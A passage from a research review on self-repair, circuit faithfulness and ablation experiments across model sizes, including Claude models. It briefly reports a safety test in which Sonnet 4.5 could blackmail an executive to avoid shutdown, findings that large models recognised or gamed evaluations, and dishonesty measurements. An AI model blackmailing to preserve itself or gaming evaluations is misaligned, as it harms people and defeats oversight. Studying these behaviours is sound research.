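Most search methods change one component at a time, so self-repair can make primary components look less important than they are, and even less important than their backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the name mover heads and the backup heads in GPT-2 Small as two groups, replacing each group's output with its values from an altered prompt. The effect was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backup heads, so the backups appeared to be five times as important. The researchers then kept components downstream of the ablated group from compensating by holding them at their values from the intact run. This reversed the order, with an effect of 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

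#### A score for necessity

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablate the circuit itself, as in a completeness test, and turn the damage into a necessity score that they call "kill". In the notation used for faithfulness,

$$\text{kill} = \frac{m(M) - m(M \setminus C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* \ *C* is the model with the circuit ablated and everything else free to respond. If the logit difference falls from 4.0 to 1.6 without the circuit, and to 1.0 without any attention heads, the score is 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.8. A circuit that leaves out the backup heads scores badly here because they take over when it is gone. A high score can also come from breaking something that every task needs, so the researchers subtract the average damage to other tasks to get a further score, "net".

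Their search method ablates sets of heads together, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones, so that a head and its backup often fall in the same set. They ran it on five tasks in each of GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With one setting per model, its average necessity score was 0.65, barely above the 0.64 for exact tests of one head at a time, while the better of two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.51. In GPT-2 Small, the method was within a few hundredths of the best simple methods on nearly every task. Its advantage over the approximate methods was clearer in Llama, where it led on faithfulness, necessity and net. On Llama's slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for the exact tests.

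Pinning did not always help. When the researchers pinned every eligible downstream head during the search, all three scores fell in GPT-2 Small and Llama. In Qwen3, the net score improved, but faithfulness and necessity got worse. They suggest Qwen3 may have many backup heads that serve several tasks, though they did not investigate this.

#### Finding backups directly

Another approach is to ablate the known primary heads first and then see which other heads have become important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ablate each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary heads already gone. A head's score is the increase in its effect:

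$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated alone})$$

Here *S* is the set of primary heads, *u* is the head under test, and ℰ is the size of the change in the model's output. A head that matters equally with and without the primary heads scores 0, however important it is. A dormant backup scores high because ablating it changes the output only when the primary heads are missing.

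For IOI in GPT-2 Small, removing the three name movers leaves 141 heads, eight of which are known backups. Gong and colleagues measure success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Ablating heads one at a time gives an AUC of 0.60, not much better than guessing. The best of the other methods that use only the intact model gives 0.67, and conditional co-ablation gives 0.94. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on removing the name movers specifically.

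This comparison somewhat favours conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by how their contributions changed after the name movers were ablated. Repeating something close to that measurement gives an AUC of 0.97 but, unlike conditional co-ablation, requires knowing which two names to compare. The evidence from other models is weaker because the baseline was easy to beat. In eight models from six other families, adding the heads that conditional co-ablation selected completed circuits better than adding the same number of random heads.

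If the strength of self-repair changes with model size, so does the distortion. At the repair percentages from the matched-damage test in Pythia, ablating a head that contributes 1.0 logit would cause no drop at 410 million parameters and a drop of 0.68 logits at 12 billion. The same search would miss the head in the smaller model and find it in the larger one, so the two circuits would differ even if the models worked the same way.

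### Which comparisons across sizes are sound

A comparison is sound when both models are tested with the same task, ablation, unit, size budget and metric. The prompts and altered prompts must match exactly, and both models must clearly beat the baseline. Publishing the raw scores of the model, the circuit and the fully ablated model alongside the ratio would let readers check this. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the same ablation rule can still disrupt one model more than another, so a difference in faithfulness should at least remain when mean ablation is replaced with resample ablation.

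The size budget is harder to match because it can be set as a share of the edges or as a number of edges. One per cent of the edges is 325 in GPT-2 Small but 3,867 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits in larger models tend to have more edges but take up a smaller share of the graph, so which model appears to have the simpler circuit can depend on which measure is used. Comparing faithfulness at a single size is also risky. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* reports a score of 0.07 for a circuit in Gemma and suggests that the circuit needs many more components to capture the full mechanism. Plotting faithfulness against both the share and the number of edges would avoid mistaking a small budget for a poor explanation.

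MIB's IOI results meet most of these conditions. They support the modest conclusion that EAP-IG circuits match the average logit difference about equally well in models from 117 million to 8 billion parameters. The four models come from different families, so the results can't isolate the effect of size. Tigges and colleagues' comparison within Pythia isolates it better because it covers a single family with the same performance target at every size.

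## What has been measured in frontier and near-frontier models

The largest model in the MIB comparison has 8 billion parameters. Some of the most detailed published experiments on more capable models come from Anthropic, which has access to the internals of its Claude models. Their results can't be compared directly with the earlier figures for smaller models, because the researchers divided the models into different parts and used different tests.

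*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) develops its method on a small 18-layer research model and also applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 as its lightweight model. The paper gives no parameter count for either model. A companion study uses the method to examine nine kinds of behaviour in Haiku.

### Building a replacement model

Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers from millions of learned features. Few features are active on any one token, and ideally each responds to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a number ending in 6.

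Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed output of that MLP layer and every later one. If *x<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the residual stream at layer *ℓ*, the feature activations *a<sup>ℓ</sup>* and the reconstructed MLP output *ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup>* are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

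JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the *W* matrices to reduce the squared difference between the real and the reconstructed outputs, and a penalty keeps most features inactive.

The replacement model uses these reconstructions in place of the real MLP outputs and runs the attention layers as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy cases by choosing only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure applies only to this research model, not to Claude.

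Haiku's transcoder reproduced the MLP outputs with a reported normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model. Haiku's error was higher even though its transcoder had three times as many features (30 million instead of 10 million) and more of them active on each token (235 instead of 88). This may mean that larger models are harder to approximate. But the two transcoders also differed in training data and sparsity penalties, and an error in MLP outputs doesn't translate directly into a loss of performance.

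A replacement model that gives a different output from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues built a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they studied. They added back the reconstruction error at every layer and position, and froze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. This version matches the original's output exactly on that prompt.

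### Drawing an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model arrives at its output. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the reconstruction errors and the candidate output tokens. With the attention patterns and normalisation frozen, one feature's effect on another's input is linear, so each edge has a simple weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

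Here *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of the source feature *s*, and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the strength of its connection to the target *t*. Suppose one feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to the target, and another has an activation of 2 and a connection of −0.3. They contribute 2.0 and −0.6. If an error node adds 0.4, the target's total input is 1.8, and the target is active if this exceeds its threshold.

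The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and discard the weakest. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They then manually group features with similar roles.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter, which then promote "DAG".

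Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of unexplained errors. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the most important nodes comes from sources other than errors. (This is unrelated to the completeness test for circuits.) The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that traces back to the prompt. If features supply 90% of the output's input, and 80% of those features' input comes from the prompt's tokens, the replacement score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In one example from the 18-layer model, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

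### Testing the graph by intervention

A graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They usually set each feature in the group to the negative of its normal activation.

In their test on "36+59=" in Haiku, the graph has one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in "36", the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The paths for size still led to a number in the nineties, but the last digit changed. Suppressing the final 9 in "59" produced 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98, since 9+9=18, but it would have given 92 in the second case, since 6+6=12.

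Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. With the attention patterns fixed, changing a feature almost has to change the features it feeds directly, because the graph's edges are computed from the same weights. A meaningful test measures whether the effect continues to features further along the path and to the output.

Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also made matching changes to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two models' responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. The sizes of the responses diverged much more than their directions. The researchers suspect this is because the local replacement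 model has no working normalisation, which is one of the mechanisms behind self-repair in smaller models.

### Why these figures are not circuit faithfulness

The 50% agreement measures how well the replacement model imitates the original. It does not show whether a small part of the original is enough, because the test kept the whole attention system and all the transcoder's features instead of ablating everything outside a circuit.

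Faithfulness would be uninformative for the local replacement model, because the error terms make it match the original model on its prompt by construction. The replacement model would score 1 even if its features were meaningless and the error terms accounted for most of its output. The completeness and replacement scores can reveal this problem, but they are calculated by summing edge weights in the graph, without ablating anything.

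The simplified diagrams are closest to what earlier researchers called circuits, but Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not test whether these diagrams are sufficient. The diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a prompt as a mathematics problem. This is reasonable for an explanation, but it means that for a diagram of addition in Haiku there is no figure comparable to the 87% for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" in a different sense, to mean that the original model and the replacement respond alike to interventions.

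The method also has trouble with behaviour that depends on where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text after "(b)", but did not show how the model had picked 1945. They found many such cases and called the graphs "essentially useless" in some of them. The Chinchilla 70B study focused instead on the attention heads that select the letter.

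### How much self-repair the method can detect

Ameisen and colleagues recognised that self-repair could interfere with their tests, because a normally inactive feature might respond to an ablation and reduce its effect. They used the rank correlation of 0.72 to check for this, but a rank correlation compares only the order of the effects. If the rest of the network offset 70% of every ablation's effect, the order and the correlation would stay the same. The check could detect compensation only if it differed enough between features to change the order.

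Holding the attention patterns fixed also prevents one of the main forms of self-repair in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, backup heads take over partly by attending more to the correct name. The researchers also hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values in the layers where they intervene, so nothing in those layers can compensate either. These precautions make it easier to test one path in a graph, but they remove much of the possible repair from the measured effect.

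Setting features to zero often had too little effect to change the prediction, so the researchers had to push them to negative multiples of their usual activation. This looks like self-repair, but the researchers suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps running. These experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The graphs could also miss a dormant backup, because by default they include only active features, and the backup becomes active only after the primary mechanism is removed. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would activate. This resembles the conditional co-ablation that Gong and colleagues later used on attention heads.

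### Comparing the research model with Haiku

In their addition experiments, Ameisen and colleagues compared a small 18-layer model with the larger Haiku and found similar families of features in both. Some features respond to the numbers being added, others combine particular pairs of last digits, and others represent the sum. The features in the 18-layer model were less precise, which may explain why it got 98.6% of the problems right while Haiku got all of them.

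This comparison supports the view that models of different sizes learn similar mechanisms, at least for a task both can do well. The two models' sizes are undisclosed, so the comparison can't be placed on the same scale as the Pythia results. It also doesn't help estimate magnitudes.

Researchers outside Anthropic can use the method on open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for this, *circuit-tracer*. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by five organisations. The library calculates the direct effect of each active feature on the output and lets users change features and observe the result. Users could therefore calculate self-repair with it, although for features instead of attention heads.

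The compute needed to train transcoders rises quickly with model size. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. That is 18 times the processor time for a model 4.5 times as large, partly because they assumed more features and more training text for the larger one.

### Ablations in Claude Sonnet 4.5

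In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which includes ablations in more recent Claude models. Most of its experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers repeated some on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They looked for internal representations of concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

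Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, on average, at the same token and all later ones. With *h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>* the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and position *t*,

$$J_{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The average covers a thousand prompts. Multiplying *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* by the model's output matrix gives one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case in which *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* changes nothing. At any position, only a few dozen of these directions are strongly active, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the residual stream. The researchers call this part of the model's activity the J-space.

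#### Swapping one concept for another

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The direction for "spider" is active in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, though the word never appears. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

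The success rate of a swap also depends on the strength of the intervention, so, like a repair percentage, it is not a fixed property of the model. In another set of 192 swaps, 76 produced the intended answer, and doubling the strength raised this to 101.

In a further experiment, the researchers built a separate representation of each unspoken concept by averaging the model's activations over prompts that implied it, then split that representation into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, while swapping the rest did so on 28%. When they repeated the second swap but held the relevant J-space directions at their original values, the answer changed on only 6%. So after the original second swap, later layers apparently wrote the new concept into the J-space, and most of the effect on the answer came that way.

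This experiment resembles the Pythia test in which Gupta and colleagues held the backup heads fixed, because both block a response to see how much it contributed. But the layers in Sonnet 4.5 were passing on a change the researchers had introduced, whereas self-repair offsets a change. A network that can rebuild a concept this way might also restore one that an experimenter has removed, though this experiment doesn't measure how much it would restore.

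#### Removing the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, across a range of layers, sparing those for words the model was about to output. Even the heaviest version of this removal hardly affected performance on MMLU, classifying sentiment, or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarisation and several other tasks fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

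This measures tolerance, as do the benchmark scores of Llama-2-70B after losing layers. Sonnet 4.5 may do well on MMLU without the J-space because other parts of the model compensate, or because it doesn't need the J-space for those questions. The researchers favour the second explanation. Their method also leaves little room for repair, since it removes the directions again at each layer in the range.

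Their ablation of attention heads is closer to the experiments on smaller models. They used only the weights to identify heads that copy J-space directions strongly and accurately between positions, and selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. Zeroing these heads' outputs changed Sonnet 4.5's most likely next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the same number of random heads in the same layers. The J-space changed more than the output did. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of its 25 leading tokens remained, compared with 86% for random heads. The model's success rate at reporting a concept the researchers had planted fell from 54% to 9%.

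Removing this specialised group of heads may have barely changed the output because there was little to repair. The researchers selected the heads for what they copy, not for a large direct effect on the next token. The most likely token is also a coarse measure, since it often stays the same despite a sizeable loss in logits. The 5% is therefore weak evidence of strong self-repair, and it can't be converted into a repair percentage without the heads' direct effects.

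#### Removing awareness of a test

One ablation shows why these questions matter for safety testing. Researchers placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown. In the intact model, directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active, and the model stated that the situation was a test in 71% of runs. Removing such directions reduced this to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs.

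In most of the remaining runs, the model declined on ethical grounds. Sonnet 4.5 had at least two reasons to refuse, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's OR gate, and removing one usually left the other. The ablation could therefore change behaviour only slightly even if recognising the test mattered in the intact model and no component became more active afterwards.

### Models, sizes and measurements

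The table lists the Claude experiments alongside results from large open models and a mixture-of-experts model. The first two rows show the largest models in these studies that have a comparable figure for self-repair or circuit faithfulness.

| Study | Model | Size | What the researchers measured | Self-repair or circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Pythia-12B | 12B | Output harm after a known deficit | Self-repair |
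| Mueller and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | Circuit against full model at ten sizes | Faithfulness |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla | 70B | Direct effects, and 45 components inserted together | Neither in the usual sense |
| Csordás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 70B | Change in later layers after skipping one | Neither |
| Gromov and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | 70B | Benchmark accuracy after removing layers | Neither |
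| Xu | OLMoE | 7B, about 1B used per token | When attention heads take on their roles | Neither |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Research model | 18 layers, parameters undisclosed | Agreement with a replacement model, graph scores, interventions | Neither |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Reconstruction error, graphs and interventions on single prompts | Neither |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Undisclosed | Concept swaps, J-space ablation, head ablation | Neither |

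Experiments on 70-billion-parameter models and on Claude show that researchers can remove parts of such models and get interpretable results. The gap is due more to what they record in these experiments than to their ability to intervene. They would also need the removed part's direct contribution to calculate self-repair, and they would have to specify a circuit and ablate everything else to calculate faithfulness.

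### Features of frontier models that the small models lacked

Many large models differ from GPT-2 Small in architecture as well as size. They use a mixture of experts, in which each MLP layer contains several networks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them to run on each token. The router reads the residual stream, so ablating an earlier head could change which experts run. A newly selected expert could then compensate for the ablation, or the change could make the damage worse. Pythia and GPT-2 have no equivalent mechanism.

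Xu's OLMoE results show that induction heads can form as early in a model with experts as in one without. This is somewhat reassuring about the attention part of a circuit, but it does not show how the experts respond to an ablation. The definition of a direct effect also assumes that everything downstream stays fixed, which in these models must include the router's choices.

#### Training after pretraining

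Frontier models also go through extensive training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its answers. The clearest evidence that later training can change self-repair comes from Ahmad and colleagues, who found lower repair percentages in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Those models had ordinary instruction tuning and were measured on a true-or-false task. Heavier reinforcement learning could have a larger, smaller or opposite effect.

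In an experiment on Haiku 4.5, a newly trained behaviour depended largely on a limited set of directions. The Jacobian lens researchers trained the model to explain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. It then behaved more honestly even without an interruption. On a test of whether it would admit to inventing a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, reversing most of the improvement. The same removal left the original model's score at 0.25.

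On a second test, about following hidden instructions to deceive a user, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also made the original model worse, from 0.38 to 0.48. The difference between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three-quarters of the benefit remained. Looking at the trained model alone would overstate the loss as about half the gain. Other routes evidently supported the behaviour on this test, but the scores don't show whether those routes were already active or responded to the ablation.

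#### Long reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, while most studies of repair and faithfulness score a single next token. Writing gives a model another way to recover from damage, because it can store an intermediate result in the text and read it later. It may also correct its mistakes as it writes. The usual definition of self-repair excludes both kinds of recovery, because it compares direct and total effects within one pass through the network.

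Sonnet 4.5 withstood the J-space ablation much better on grade-school mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which is some evidence that written reasoning makes a model more robust to ablation. The researchers conclude that the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space. These were ordinary written solutions to short problems, much shorter than the reasoning some frontier models produce.

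The result also complicates any comparison with small models. If a model loses half of a head's contribution at one token but still reaches the right answer a hundred tokens later, its self-repair at that token is only 50%. Scoring only the final answer would make the repair look complete, even if every forward pass compensated less than Pythia-410M did.

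## Experiments that would settle the question

The three views about scale lead to different predictions for models larger than Pythia-12B, the largest model for which these studies report a self-repair figure. The views differ on whether net repair keeps falling, whether repair is a fixed coupling or a response to damage, and whether a circuit with a fixed share of a model's heads stays equally faithful as models grow.

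In the table, "findings carry over" means that the magnitudes carry over, which is more than most supporters of small-model research claim.

| Disputed point | Findings carry over | Repair weakens with size | Figures depend on the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net repair above 12B | Stays near a third of the deficit | Keeps falling, perhaps to zero | The gap between small and large models shrinks when doses are equal |
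| Response to increasing damage | The same types of head respond in the same proportion | Less response for each logit removed | A straight line at natural doses, with a similar relative slope at every size |
| Faithfulness at a fixed share of heads | Equal at every size | No direct prediction, but removing the main heads does more damage in larger models | The trend changes with the type of ablation or the metric |

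### Results that would refute each view

The curves fitted to the Pythia results give 34% repair at 70 billion parameters if the decline has levelled off, 13% if it is gradual and −30% if it follows a straight line. Among the three smallest Pythia models, the repair percentages have a standard deviation of 13 points. If separately trained 70B models vary as much, a single model could distinguish 34% from −30%, but not 34% from 13%. An average over three models would have a standard error of about 7 points, which would probably be enough to distinguish 34% from 13%.

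If several 70B models repaired about a third of an ablation's effect, that would refute the claim that self-repair keeps declining as models grow. Repair near zero would refute the claim that the percentages found in small models carry over to large ones. If the gap between small and large models stays the same when the ablations are equally strong, the choice of ablation did not cause it.

To test for a fixed coupling, researchers would vary the dose in small steps. If many components began to help only outside the natural range, that would refute Ahmad and colleagues' account. Ahmad and colleagues also damaged their models in an unrelated way, by adding a trained perturbation at every layer. They tested 31 directions with the swap, the perturbation and both together, and 15 came to support the right answer on both true and false statements in all three tests. This fits a fixed coupling,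 but a backup that detects a missing signal might also respond in all three, so the dose test is more informative.

A coupling could also be fixed within each model but weaker in larger ones. Ahmad and colleagues would then be right about the mechanism, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* would be right about the trend.

### A self-repair experiment

The experiment needs one family of models ranging from under 1 billion to at least 70 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fits best because it has seven dense models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. (A dense model uses all its parameters on every token.) Meta's Llama 3.1 reaches 405 billion parameters but comes in only three sizes, the smallest with 8 billion.

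IOI alone is too narrow a test. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used four other tasks that also have matched prompts and a clear wrong answer: subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated list of words, and tracking which object is in which box. GPT-2 Small can barely do the box task, so at least one task is near the limit of a small model's ability.

For each model and task, the procedure would be:

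1. Rank the heads by direct effect on exploratory prompts, and choose ablations that remove the same amount from every model. Gupta and colleagues used three targets, of about 0.43, 0.86 and 1.71 logits.
2. Fix those choices and apply them to new prompts, measuring the deficit again. In Pythia-1.4B, the deficit on new prompts missed the middle target by more than the 10% tolerance.
3. Repeat with calibrated doses, keeping zero ablation as one condition so that the results remain comparable with Pythia.
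4. Hold the responding heads at their intact values and measure the extra harm.

The last step needs two controls, both of which Gupta and colleagues used. Holding fixed the heads that barely respond should add little harm, and replacing an intact value with itself should change nothing. The deficit also needs to be measured again in this step, because holding the backup heads fixed can change it. In Pythia-1.4B, the deficit fell from 0.756 to 0.707 logits because one retrieval head was only weakened and its output could still change.

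Using their selection rule, Gupta and colleagues found 27 retrieval heads in Pythia-1B and 389 in Pythia-12B. A 72B model could have many more, each contributing little, so an experiment might have to ablate far more of them to produce the same deficit.

#### Training seeds

Two models can differ in self-repair just because they were trained from different random seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides nine extra training runs for each of the smaller Pythia models, up to 410 million parameters. Measuring repair in all ten versions of Pythia-410M would take little compute and would show how much of the published trend could be chance. If repair varies by 20 points between runs, the levelling-off at 12B is very weak evidence of an effect of scale.

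Repeated runs are much harder to find for larger models. The same paper describes ten models with the Llama 2 7B design trained from different seeds, but their checkpoints were not public in March 2025. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, since most were built for particular research or commercial reasons. Testing several model families could partly replace repeated runs. If self-repair decreases with model size in Qwen, Llama and OLMo as well as Pythia, chance is an unlikely explanation.

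#### A mixture-of-experts model near a trillion parameters

The same tests could then run on an open mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi-K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Each ablation would need two versions, one where the routers choose experts freely and one where every token goes to the experts it used in the intact run. Suppose an ablation removes 0.8 logits of direct contribution, and the score falls by 0.5 with free routers and 0.6 with fixed ones. Total repair is then 0.3 logits, and rerouting accounts for 0.1 of that.

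*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models whose first few layers choose experts by applying a fixed rule to the token's identity, regardless of what the residual stream contains, so an ablation can't change the routing there. But these models use learned routers in their later layers, and most self-repair in small models happens in later layers, so experiments would still need to hold the routing fixed.

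### Tools for large open models

Researchers can already run this experiment on dense models, but software for the largest mixture-of-experts models needs more work. *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers thirteen circuit-search methods and can load more than 200 model architectures, but it validates seven of the methods only on IOI in GPT-2.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research computing project, lets people intervene on open models without hosting them. A researcher writes the intervention with a Python package called NNsight, and the service runs it on a shared copy of the model (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF*, 2025). In April 2026, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* listed Llama 3.1 405B and offered to load other models on request, including training checkpoints. The service is free and also hosts DeepSeek-R1 models, according to NDIF's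 *Get Started*. *nnterp* (2025) gives NNsight users one interface for many architectures, so they can run the same ablation code on different model families with less risk of changing the wrong part of the model.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) splits Llama and Qwen models of up to 70 billion parameters across several processors on the researcher's own hardware. It focuses on reading and steering activations rather than ablating heads.

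*vLLM-Lens*, an open-source plug-in for the inference engine vLLM, may be the best option for models near a trillion parameters. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples in Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100 processors. But the tool reads and changes only the residual stream, so a researcher would have to add code to ablate attention heads. That code is slightly awkward to write because vLLM can split one layer's heads across several processors, while each of those processors has the same copy of the residual stream.

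### A faithfulness experiment

Researchers could also compare circuits in the Qwen2.5 models, using attention heads as the unit and leaving all MLP layers running. Using edges would give more detail, but testing every edge exactly takes too much compute in a large model. Another version could include MLP layers as candidates for the circuit, since leaving them all running makes every circuit perform much better.

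The experiments should limit circuit size both as a share of the model's heads and as a fixed number of heads. One per cent of the heads is one head in GPT-2 Small, 10 in Llama 3.1 8B and 64 in a model with 6,400, so 5% is a more sensible minimum for the smallest models. Also testing circuits of exactly 50 heads would show whether larger models need more heads or only a similar share.

Researchers should also choose the summary score in advance, because the choice could reverse a trend with model size. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it changed which of two sets of circuits for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B ranked higher. One set worked from the smallest sizes, while the other scored zero until it included about 1% of the heads and then overshot the model. The second set did better on both CPR and CMD, but the first did better, by 0.76 to 0.59, on a score that gives more weight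 to small circuits.

The search method can favour either faithfulness or necessity. Matryoshka Attribution learns by ablating everything outside a circuit, and it did relatively well on faithfulness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method learns by ablating the circuit itself, and it did better on necessity. Ranking heads by exact single-head ablation is more neutral, although it can miss backup heads. Running all three on every model would show whether a trend depends on the search method.

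The researchers would then test each circuit for faithfulness and necessity, and measure how much ablating it harms the other tasks. Results from Qwen3-1.7B show why the last test is worth the extra runs. One version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on necessity in four of five tasks, but for three tasks, ablating its circuit harmed the other tasks more on average than the task the circuit was meant to explain. Its top-ranked heads were often the same across tasks, so removing them disrupted processing that many tasks share.

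The necessity test can also show whether self-repair weakens with scale. If backup heads compensate less in larger models, removing only the main heads in a large model should do nearly as much damage as removing the main heads and their backups. In a small model, removing the backups too should do much more damage.

Random sets of heads would provide a baseline, and repeated searches on different prompts would show how much the score varies by chance. It would also make sense to leave out any model that beats its fully ablated version by less than, say, one logit.

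#### Tasks that only large models can do

vLLM-Lens cites Read and colleagues (2026), who found that Kimi-K2.5 could recognise an evaluation and that GLM-5, another very large open model, gamed one. They did not find the same in smaller models.

For such tasks, researchers could test whether a large model combines circuits that it also uses for simpler tasks. For the question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, they would find one circuit for naming the animal and another for the number of legs on a spider, then test the two together on the full question. A faithfulness of 0.9 would suggest that the model answers by combining the two steps. A score no better than that of random circuits of equal size would suggest that the model uses some other method, which studying simple tasks in small models would not reveal.

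### Separating size from other causes

Even a clear trend in Qwen2.5 might not be due to size. In Pythia, the decline could come from the amount of training per parameter, which can be tested with the saved checkpoints. Pythia-410M reached Pythia-12B's final ratio of about 25 tokens per parameter after roughly 5,000 of its 143,000 training steps. If that early checkpoint also repairs only a third of the damage, the decline is probably due to training per parameter. If it repairs everything, size is the more likely cause. The early model may only just have learned IOI, so the test should also include a later checkpoint.

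A similar comparison needs intermediate checkpoints from newer and larger models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used OLMo 2 at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, along with several 7B models from other projects. Researchers also need to know which training run produced each checkpoint. Gupta and colleagues had to leave out the intermediate checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B and 12B because they could not establish this.

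#### Base and post-trained models

A base model and its post-trained version have the same size and architecture, so any difference in repair comes from the post-training. Ahmad and colleagues compared such models only on statements that both versions classified correctly, which left between 240 and 535 statement pairs for each model family. This rule is worth keeping because otherwise the two versions would be tested on different statements.

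The deficit should match between the base and instruction-tuned models, both in logits and as a share of the intact score. In Mistral, the base model's score was about a seventh of the instruction-tuned model's. Removing 0.8 logits from both would therefore remove a much larger share of the base model's score, and a difference in repair might only reflect that mismatch.

#### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

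It is unclear whether a mixture-of-experts model's size should be measured by its active or total parameters when predicting self-repair. Comparing OLMoE with dense models would test this, since repair like a dense 1B model's would favor the active count and repair like a dense 7B model's would favor the total. The answer would change forecasts for frontier models, because a trillion-parameter model with 49 billion active parameters could be placed on the trend at either size. OLMo 1B and OLMoE are a reasonable starting pair, but their training differed, and a proper test needs models trained on the same text.

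#### Short answers and long reasoning

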